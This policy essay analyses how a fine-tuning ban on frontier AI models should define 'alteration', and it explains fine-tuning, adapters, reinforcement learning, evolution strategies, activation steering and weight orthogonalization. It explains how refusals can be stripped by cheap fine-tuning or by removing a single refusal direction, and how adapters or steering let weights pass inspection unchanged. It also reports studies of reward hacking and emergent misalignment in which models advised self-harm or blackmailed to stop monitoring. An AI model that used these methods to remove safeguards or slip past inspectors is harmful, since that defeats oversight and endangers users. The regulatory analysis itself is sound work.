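# Which modifications a fine-tuning ban on frontier AI models should cover

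## What the prohibition protects and what can be changed in a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Some researchers and campaign groups want governments to stop companies from training more powerful models, and several of their plans would still let people use existing ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one such plan, an international regime in which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes training cheaper, while ordinary use of existing models continued. Barnett, who works at the Machine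 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects this continued use to reduce the economic and political burden of restraint.

Such a regime leaves open what people may do to a permitted model. An agreement could add a rule that people may run existing models but not alter them. The obvious name for this rule is a fine-tuning ban, because further training, or fine-tuning, is the best-known way to alter a model. But some other ways involve no training, so the rule needs to define "alter". A drafter can hardly write that definition without knowing where in a model its behavior comes from.

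### How a model produces its output

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that does arithmetic with them. In training, a computer sets the weights by repeating three steps an enormous number of times. It gives the model some text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and their behavior comes from this process rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

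Running the finished model is called inference. The program cuts the input into short pieces of text (tokens), turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication by the weights. The temporary numbers produced in these layers are called activations. The calculation ends with a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The activations differ with every input, but the weights stay the same however long people use the model.

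After its main training, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore give it safety training, which aims to make it refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend. The results are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate file that an inspector could seal.

What comes out of a model depends on three ingredients:

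*output = F(W, C, x)*

*W* stands for the stored weights. *C* is the inference code, the program and settings that run the weights. *x* is the context, everything the model receives as input, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far. The choice of each token usually involves some chance, so *W*, *C* and *x* determine the probability of each output rather than a single output.

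A drafter should distinguish between two parts of the inference code. The core carries out the model's own arithmetic, which turns the input into scores for the next token. The surrounding software includes the sampler that picks a token from the scores, filters that block certain requests or replies, and programs that connect the model to tools such as a web browser. Someone can therefore change a model's behavior by modifying the weights, the core computation, the input or the surrounding software.

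Fine-tuning changes *W* or adds a small set of new trained weights to it. Activation steering leaves *W* unchanged and alters the core computation, changing activations while the model runs to strengthen or weaken a behavior. A prompt with hundreds of worked examples changes only *x*. Removing a filter changes the surrounding software, as does adding scaffolding, programs that let a model plan, act and check its work over many steps. Some projects combine several of these changes. For example, a developer who teaches a model to use a search engine may fine-tune it on examples of searching and then connect it to a real one, which changes both *W* and *C*.

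Policy writing often uses a coarser division. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, distinguish changes to a model's internals (its weights) from changes to its externals, such as scaffolding. Activation steering fits neither category well, because it leaves the weights file unchanged and may also leave the tools and filters around the model unchanged. In that case, an inspector who compared only the weights, tools and filters would not detect it.

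### Two aims that need different definitions

A model gains most of its knowledge during its main training, before safety training begins. Safety training mostly changes how the model responds to certain requests and erases little of that knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to acquire a chemical weapon may well still contain the relevant chemical knowledge. If so, someone who wants the answer only has to suppress the refusal. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid safety fine-tuning at relatively low cost and kept most of the model's capability.

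Williams and colleagues study downstream developers, meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that somebody else built. These developers can raise risk, even unintentionally, by weakening the model's safeguards or by making it more capable. For evidence on capability, Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, which expressed each improvement as the amount of extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation on the relevant benchmark, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so the gains left for others to add may be different now. Williams and colleagues called verifiable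 cases of actual harm "surprisingly scarce" and suggested that it is hard to trace a harm back to a modification.

A ban on altering models may aim to keep safeguards in place or to prevent gains in capability. A single definition of alteration will not serve both aims equally well.

If the ban is meant to preserve safeguards, its definition has to cover very small changes, because the amount of computation used for a change is a poor guide to how much it weakens refusals. It also has to cover changes that leave the weights alone, since steering the model or removing a filter can defeat a safeguard just as training can. Further safety training changes the weights but supports the ban's aim. An exemption for well-meant training, such as for medical use, would need more than good intentions as its test, because training on ordinary harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

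If the ban aims to prevent capability gains, the amount of computation is a usable but rough measure, at least for training. Suppressing a model's refusals adds no new skill, so it might fall outside the definition. Tools, scaffolding and longer running time would matter a great deal, and none of them requires changing the weights. The campaign group PauseAI warns that new run-time methods could drastically change what people can do with existing models, and proposes limits on publishing such methods.

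The capability aim also has a stricter and a looser version. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* distinguishes preventing any advance past today's frontier, the stricter version, from preventing only superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Someone worried about job losses might want the stricter version, since even a marginal improvement could put people out of work. MIRI's own goal is the looser one, but it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier because nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins. A modest gain from a new tool or scaffolding is tolerable under the looser version, but any such gain could violate the stricter one.

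### Three kinds of access

What a person can alter depends on how that person reaches the model.

| Access | Weights | Core computation | Input | Surrounding software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using a developer's fine-tuning service | Yes, through training that the developer runs and can limit | No | Yes | Own tools and scaffolding, but not the developer's filters |
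| Sending text only | No | No | Yes | Own tools and scaffolding, but not the developer's filters |

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change any part of it, including people who have downloaded an openly released model and the company that trained a closed one. Williams and colleagues leave the original developer out of their definition because they assume that other rules already bind it. That assumption would be unsafe under an international freeze, since the original developer has the most skill, the most chips and often the strongest commercial reason to keep improving its model. It would also be unsafe for a custodian, a body that might hold a protected model's weights and run it for others.

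In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies training examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the altered model over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, cap the amount of training, vet customers and cut them off. Williams and colleagues list these as duties that a regulator could impose. Screening can fail, and they cite a case in which researchers got harmful training past the checks on OpenAI's GPT-4. Still, a ban could close this route quickly, because only a limited number of companies would have to switch off a service.

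Customers who can only send text to a model control its input and the software they build around it, but not its weights or activations. They can still supply long sets of examples, connect the replies to tools, or have the model produce twenty answers and keep the best. A ban concerned only with safeguards could rely on the developer's filters and monitoring for these customers. A strict ban on capability gains would have to regulate what millions of customers write in their own programs, and it is hard to see how inspectors would check that.

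### How far existing proposals go

Much of the public demand for a freeze concerns new models. On November 12, 2026, a coalition of consumer and online safety groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading AI companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Under such an order, someone would have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an old model counts as a new one.

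Treaty proposals mostly rely on thresholds of training computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, recommends a threshold above which development would need oversight and could be paused. Miotti and Wasil's stricter draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets a "Moratorium Threshold" and prohibits even possessing or using systems above it. There would then be no permitted model above that threshold to modify.

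*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the ability to restrict post-training, which is training that follows a model's main training, as a separate capacity from the ability to restrict training or inference. One technical aid it lists is a model that nobody can fine-tune to unlock new dangerous capabilities. It grades the readiness of this aid as low, meaning that there is not even a working prototype or that important aspects are still undefined. For now, then, a ban would have to rely on law and inspection, because the models themselves do not resist alteration.

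None of these proposals forbids fine-tuning outright, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP; MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the same figures. People could still use older models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Only runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval.

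The draft's limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, suits the aim of preventing large capability gains but would do little to protect safeguards. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs about 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, so it would reach the limit in roughly ten weeks. Typical fine-tuning needs less. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025 trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 1 percent of the original computation is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half of what the draft allows. Scher and colleagues write that it is not feasible to stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public, but that it is feasible to prevent "large modifications" through post-training, and they don't claim the same for small ones.

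Whether small modifications matter depends on how dangerous existing models are. Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models includes any model that someone could modify into a dangerous one, and Barnett would permit inference on existing models because they fall outside it. On that view, these models would still be tolerable after modification, so banning modification adds little to the cap on training. The ban makes a substantial difference only for models that are acceptable with their safeguards but not without them. MIRI did not think frontier models had reached that point when it set its thresholds, but it noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

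For models past that point, Barnett doubts that a ban on alteration would be enough. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, yet it can run on a few, and the weights of the leading open models fill only about a terabyte. States would have to monitor even small clusters, for instance by verifying that chips run only approved models, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. Barnett advises against training such models at all, but governments that reach agreement only after companies have trained them will no longer have that option. A fine-tuning ban would then be more likely to work for models whose weights have never left a few custodians than for models that anyone can download.

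## Training that changes the weights

The term "fine-tuning" is used loosely. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) compared 48 ways of adapting a trained model and found that the term may mean updating every weight, updating only some layers, or training a small add-on called an adapter. A ban's definition of alteration needs to cover all three, along with some methods that use no example answers and others that never compute a gradient.

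### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning repeats the procedure of the original training on a much smaller body of text. The developer collects examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should give. For every example, the computer runs the model and works out how probable the model makes that answer. It then combines the results into one number, the loss, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write in essentially this form:

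*L(W) = − Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; W)*

*W* stands for the weights, *s* for the standing instructions, *u* for the user's message and *a* for the desired answer. An answer adds nothing to the loss if the model already assigns it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if that probability is low.

Next comes the gradient, a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The computer finds all the entries in one pass by working backward from the loss through the layers, a technique called backpropagation. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

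*W(new) = W − η × gradient*

The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the developer saves a new weights file. It is the same size as the old one, and most of its numbers may differ slightly from the originals.

Any sensible definition of fine-tuning covers training that changes the weights. This training leaves behind a set of training examples and a new weights file, and an inspector who has both versions of the weights can see that they differ.

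### Adapters and the meaning of "the weights"

Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the computer must store a gradient for every weight, and usually some running totals. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this memory use by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them.

A model's weights sit in many large tables of numbers, or matrices. For one such matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses their product as the correction:

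*W′ = W + BA*

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, 0.39 percent as many as *W*. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the correction can change every entry, but only in combinations of 16 patterns. Even so, training less than 1 percent of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the target task, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

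The developer can merge a finished adapter into the weights or keep it separate. To merge it, the developer multiplies *B* by *A*, adds the result to *W* and saves the sum, which produces an ordinary weights file with no visible adapter. To keep it separate, the developer stores *A* and *B* in their own file, and the inference code adds their contribution while the model runs. For an input *x*, the code computes *Wx + B(Ax)*, which equals *W′x*, so the two versions behave identically apart from rounding. However, a comparison with the original weights file would show changes throughout the merged version but none in the version with a separate adapter.

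If a treaty forbids anyone to "change the weights" of a registered model, a company that loads a separate adapter could truthfully certify that its copy of the weights matches the registered one bit for bit. A tribunal might still rule against the company, on the ground that the model's weights are whatever numbers multiply its input. The classification by Afdideh and colleagues would support that ruling, since it lists LoRA, alongside full fine-tuning, as an update of the model's parameters, and describes it as partial and modular. Drafters can settle the question in the treaty itself by adding the words "or add trained weights to it".

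A ban on training alone would cover the person who makes an adapter but not someone who downloads and uses it, because using an adapter involves no training. Adapters are also small enough to share easily. At two bytes per number, the one in the example takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for the matrix it modifies. If a model is open to download, the rule therefore has to cover loading an adapter as well as making one. If only a custodian holds the model, outsiders have nothing to attach an adapter to, so the rule can focus on what the custodian loads.

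Developers also apply these steps one after another. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained an adapter and merged it into the base model before starting a second round of training. A project that starts from a merged model starts from altered weights, so a rule that measures change has to measure it from the registered weights, not from the latest project's starting model.

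### Reinforcement learning

In the training described so far, somebody supplies the right answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model receives a task and writes several attempts. A scorer, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, gives each attempt a number. The computer then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In simplified form, the update is

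*change in W = η × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) × gradient of log p(yᵢ | x; W)*

where *yᵢ* is one attempt at task *x*, *Rᵢ* is its score and *R̄* is the average score of the group. If two of four attempts at a programming problem pass the tests, the passing attempts score 1, the failures score 0 and the average is 0.5. The update pushes the model toward the two successes and away from the two failures with equal force. Comparing attempts within a group in this way is the central idea of GRPO, one of the two dominant methods. The other, PPO, usually relies on a second trained model to estimate how good a score to expect.

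A definition of fine-tuning as training "on a dataset" or "on labeled examples" would be hard to apply when the model generates its own training material and nobody writes the target text. In this kind of training, the developer supplies a list of tasks and a program that scores the model's answers. The scores guide the training, much as example answers do in ordinary fine-tuning.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows that the effects of training can depend heavily on the scorer. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors and loopholes, and gave it hints about the loopholes. The model learned to pass nearly every test by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Its behavior also got worse outside programming. In simulated office scenarios, for example, it became more willing to frame a colleague or to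 blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes and repeated the training, the model did not learn to cheat and the wider misbehavior did not appear. An inspector who had read only the list of problems would have had little chance of telling the harmful run from the harmless one.

The experiment replicates earlier work at Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model hints about cheating. They then trained it in real programming environments, as The Decoder reported in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The cheating generalized to deception and to sabotage of safety research. Imperfect scorers are common, so a company could cause this damage while trying only to make its model better at programming.

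Jose and Stastny also trained a model without scores or question-and-answer pairs, using about 56,000 artificial documents written like ordinary web text. The documents presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, and the model afterward endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. The documents were meant to protect the model from the side effects of later reinforcement learning, but after that training it was more misaligned than models that had never seen them. The phrase "labeled examples" would not cover these documents either, since they are plain text.

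### Training without gradients

A ban on "gradient updates" would cover full fine-tuning, LoRA and the usual forms of reinforcement learning. It could miss some methods that train without backpropagation, which have improved quickly.

Evolution strategies work by trial and selection. The computer makes a number of trial versions of the model, each with its own small random disturbance added to every weight. Each version attempts the same tasks and receives a score. The computer then moves the original weights toward the disturbances that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

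*W(new) = W + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ*

Here *N* is the number of trial versions, *εₙ* is the random disturbance in version *n*, *Zₙ* is that version's score relative to the others, and *α* sets the size of the step. The cycle then repeats from the new weights. Every calculation except the final averaging is ordinary inference.

For years researchers assumed that evolution strategies could not work on language models, because a random search over billions of weights seemed hopeless. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more trial versions for networks of a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, needed only 30 for models with up to 8 billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 31.2 percent of the puzzles before training, 55.1 percent after the best reinforcement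 learning run and 66.8 percent after evolution strategies. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 8.1, 51.3 and 61.2 percent. Evolution strategies scored higher on all seven models tested, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used one group of settings for evolution strategies. The result shows that the method is practical, but not that it would match reinforcement learning on a frontier model, because Countdown is a narrow test and the models are small by frontier standards.

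People have ordinary reasons to choose evolution strategies, which need a score but no gradient. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge its own knowledge. The score depends on comparing the model's answer with its separate statement about that answer, and the researchers had no usable gradient for that comparison.

Zeroth-order methods are closely related. The computer picks a random direction, shifts all the weights slightly one way along it and measures the loss, then shifts them the other way and measures again. It compares the two losses and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The best-known version, MeZO (2023), saves a great deal of memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) puts MeZO in a group of methods with reported performance comparable to full fine-tuning, while Qiu and colleagues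 write that it did no better than the alternatives. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* also found that training a model from scratch this way takes very large numbers of trial versions, so for now these methods are better suited to altering an existing model than to building a new one.

Lawyers could dispute whether a zeroth-order method uses gradients, because it estimates a gradient from the two measurements but never computes one. A definition that doesn't mention gradients would avoid this dispute. The table shows how three narrow wordings would fare.

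| Method | Needs example answers | Uses backpropagation | Changes the original weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter trained on examples and merged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter trained on examples and kept separate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning on all weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zeroth-order training on examples | Yes | No | Yes |
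| Evolution strategies on all weights | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies on a separate adapter | No | No | No |

The last row describes a realistic case. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* notes that Jin and colleagues applied evolution strategies directly to LoRA matrices in 2024. A developer who used a scoring program in such a run would escape a ban on training with examples, a ban on gradient updates and a ban on changing the weights file. A ban defined by the result would close these gaps by covering any process that produces new or changed numbers for the model to use as weights, however they were calculated. A rule allowing only registered weights to run would also cover evolution strategies during the search itself, because every trial version is an altered model.

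### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

As noted, deliberately removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning is cheap. How often people remove them by accident matters more for the scope of a ban, because it determines whether the ban can exempt well-meant training.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now obsolete, on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After training on one of these collections, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for the Llama model. Mixing safety examples into the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7 percent at best, still more than three times its original level.

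Newer models have the same weakness, though its severity depends heavily on the training method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless examples and measured how often each model then gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
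| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When trained on 100 examples, the adapter left refusals intact or slightly stronger. With 5,000 examples, the protection was mostly gone for Llama but not for Qwen. Neither the amount of data nor the type of training is enough by itself to predict the damage.

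Guo and colleagues also tried to make the training data safer. Earlier research had attributed the harm to a minority of examples that pull the weights in a direction opposed to safety training, so the team chose the 100 examples with the least such conflict. This usually reduced the harm, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests unsafely. A regulator who screened training data for conflicting examples could likewise expect some improvement but no guarantee of safety.

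Their explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request after fine-tuning but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. To test this, they inserted the original model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. Fine-tuning also reduced general ability. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after full fine-tuning on 100 examples.

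A study from Canada's National Research Council found smaller effects on safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained adapters for four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Unlike most earlier researchers, they also tracked how well each model learned its intended task, since a real developer would keep the version that performs best. Harmful answers generally became more frequent early in training and then declined. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average.

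They also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring harm. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful question with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although they gave the user no help. Fraser and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that small changes in the test, such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers, can shift safety scores substantially. Some published figures for accidental damage are therefore probably too high. But bad measurement is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because several teams have found it with different models and judges. The evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning sometimes badly weakens refusals, and that nobody can yet predict when it will from a description of the planned training.

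### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do damage beyond removing a model's refusals of harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning GPT-4o on programming examples whose code contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for the eradication of humanity. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and published their account in *Nature* in January 2026.

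The two kinds of damage need different tests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B, then tested the model on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of trouble. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to innocent questions. An inspector who checked only whether a model still refused harmful requests could therefore pass one that gave dangerous advice to users who hadn't asked for it.

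Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. The original study's headline figure came from eight questions that its researchers chose because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein built a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete. For each model, they trained one version on insecure code and one on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two.

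The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of two repeated training runs. Three others showed it in only one. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity). Reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect than insecure code, and produced misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it.

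Other experiments also found strong effects from training on bad advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 percent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned-answer rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent for models trained on medical, financial and sports material, respectively. The test used 168 prompts outside those subjects.

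In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the broadest comparison, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items on the same subject as the training. For each behavior, they expressed the increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model behaves badly in 20 percent of cases before training and 60 percent afterward, it scores 0.5 because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

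Average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Versions trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the change. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, contrary to Schreiber and Goldstein. Neither result is decisive. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and tested no model above 70 billion weights, while the consistent cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's study were all above 200 billion. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect a general loss of ability, since the model lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of competence. The effect of model size matters because a freeze would protect some of the largest models.

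Qwen3.8-27B might have scored near zero because it is more robust than most models, or because the adapter reached only part of its unusual architecture. The adapter left one of the main processing pathways untouched in 48 of the model's 64 layers, which Domingues and colleagues suggest may explain the score. If so, another adapter of similar size, attached elsewhere, might have a much larger effect, and a count of trained numbers would not distinguish the two.

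The same study shows that a short test can easily miss a change. After training on insecure code, the eight models averaged no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, but they scored 0.18 for discrimination on the longer test.

Most of these datasets contain bad answers that a careful developer would reject, so they provide only limited evidence about well-meant training. But Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers produced emergent misalignment by training on innocuous material, such as unusual aesthetic preferences, and the reinforcement learning experiments produced it with programming tasks.

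### Fine-tuning that keeps or restores safe behavior

Developers can often avoid the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced this misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. With medical advice, the misalignment always appeared too early to keep that much of the skill. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tests another approach, which constrains how often safety may get worse during fine-tuning. This improved performance on the task with fewer safety failures than standard methods that average the two goals.

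Jose and Stastny tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where the developer tells the model during training that cheating on the training tasks is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its broader behavior stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This success may depend on the setting, since Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

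Safety lost in fine-tuning can be restored afterwards, sometimes with few examples. Guo and colleagues reduced unsafe answers to zero with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and generates an extra component tailored to each fine-tuned model when the model runs. This cut harmful outputs to near zero and preserved accuracy on the task.

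Some repairs to misaligned models are less robust than they first appear. Rao and colleagues trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first, the model recovered after only 40 good examples and then resisted further corruption. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

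A model repaired with common countermeasures can also pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that some of these cues are harmless prompts, and that the countermeasures reduced the rate of misbehavior even when the cues were present. Passing standard tests after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that the safeguards survived, but it is too weak to be the only condition for exempting a developer from the ban.

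## Activation steering and weight orthogonalization

Fine-tuning changes a model through many small steps, but someone who holds the weights can also change certain behaviors with one short calculation. Applying the calculation while the model runs is a form of activation steering, and applying it once to the stored weights is weight orthogonalization. The two methods can produce identical outputs, although only weight orthogonalization alters the weights file.

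### Directions in the activations

The activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, typically several thousand. The list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list. Many concepts correspond roughly to one direction, including sentiment, honesty and the language of a text. The more strongly a concept is present in the text, the further the activations lie along its direction. Exceptions include the days of the week, which models represent as a circle, according to research cited in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026).

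Let *h* be the list of activations and *d* a direction of length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Multiplying each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *d* and adding the products gives a single number, written *dᵀh*, which measures how far *h* lies along *d*. The simplest kind of steering adds a fixed vector *c* to the activations, which moves them along a chosen direction by the same amount every time:

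*h′ = h + c*

Steering by projection takes away whatever amount of the direction is present:

*h′ = h − d(dᵀh)*

The best-known result is about refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and identified one direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Removing it made the models stop refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

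### The same change in the code and in the weights

Suppose that a list of numbers *z* enters one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, and that the result is *h = Wz*. Steering by projection then gives

*h′ = Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z*

The expression in brackets does not contain *z*, so it is the same for every input. Anyone who knows *d* can work it out in advance and store it as a new matrix:

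*W′ = W − ddᵀW*

From then on, *W′z* equals the steered result, and the program that runs the model needs no steering code.

A case with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let *d* = (0.6, 0.8), let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and let the input be *z* = (1, 2). The unmodified model computes

*h* = (2×1 + 1×2, 1×1 + 3×2) = (4, 7)

The amount of *h* along *d* is 0.6×4 + 0.8×7 = 8. Steering subtracts 8 times *d*, which is (4.8, 6.4), and leaves *h′* = (−0.8, 0.6). The amount of *h′* along *d* is 0.6×(−0.8) + 0.8×0.6 = 0, so steering has removed the direction completely.

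To make the change in the weights instead, first compute *dᵀW*, which is (2, 3). Multiplying this row by the column *d* gives a matrix with the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting that from *W* leaves *W′* with the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). For the same input,

*W′z* = (0.8×1 − 0.8×2, −0.6×1 + 0.6×2) = (−0.8, 0.6)

The result matches the steered one, and it would match for any other input. But all four stored numbers have changed.

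A full model has many matrices, and its activations work like a running total to which each layer adds. If nothing added contains any of *d*, the total cannot contain any either. Arditi and colleagues use this to prove the equivalence for a whole model. The equivalence holds only if the edit covers every matrix and every bias (a stored constant that a layer adds to its result) that contributes to the total. If the edit misses some of them, they add part of *d* back, so the model's outputs would differ from those of a fully steered model.

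This equivalence creates a problem for any rule that covers only the weights or only the inference code. A company that steers its model, like one that loads a separate adapter, can truthfully certify that its weights file matches the registered one, while a company that orthogonalizes the weights can truthfully certify that it runs the registered inference code. Customers of the steering and orthogonalizing companies would receive the same answers, apart from rounding differences. If the treaty covered only changes to weights, the orthogonalizing company could comply by moving its edit into the code, without changing how its model behaves. The distinction already matters in policy, since an EU study classes steering as no change to the model.

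A ban on further training would miss both companies. Orthogonalization uses no gradients and no examples of harmful answers, and it takes so little arithmetic that no realistic FLOP threshold would catch it.

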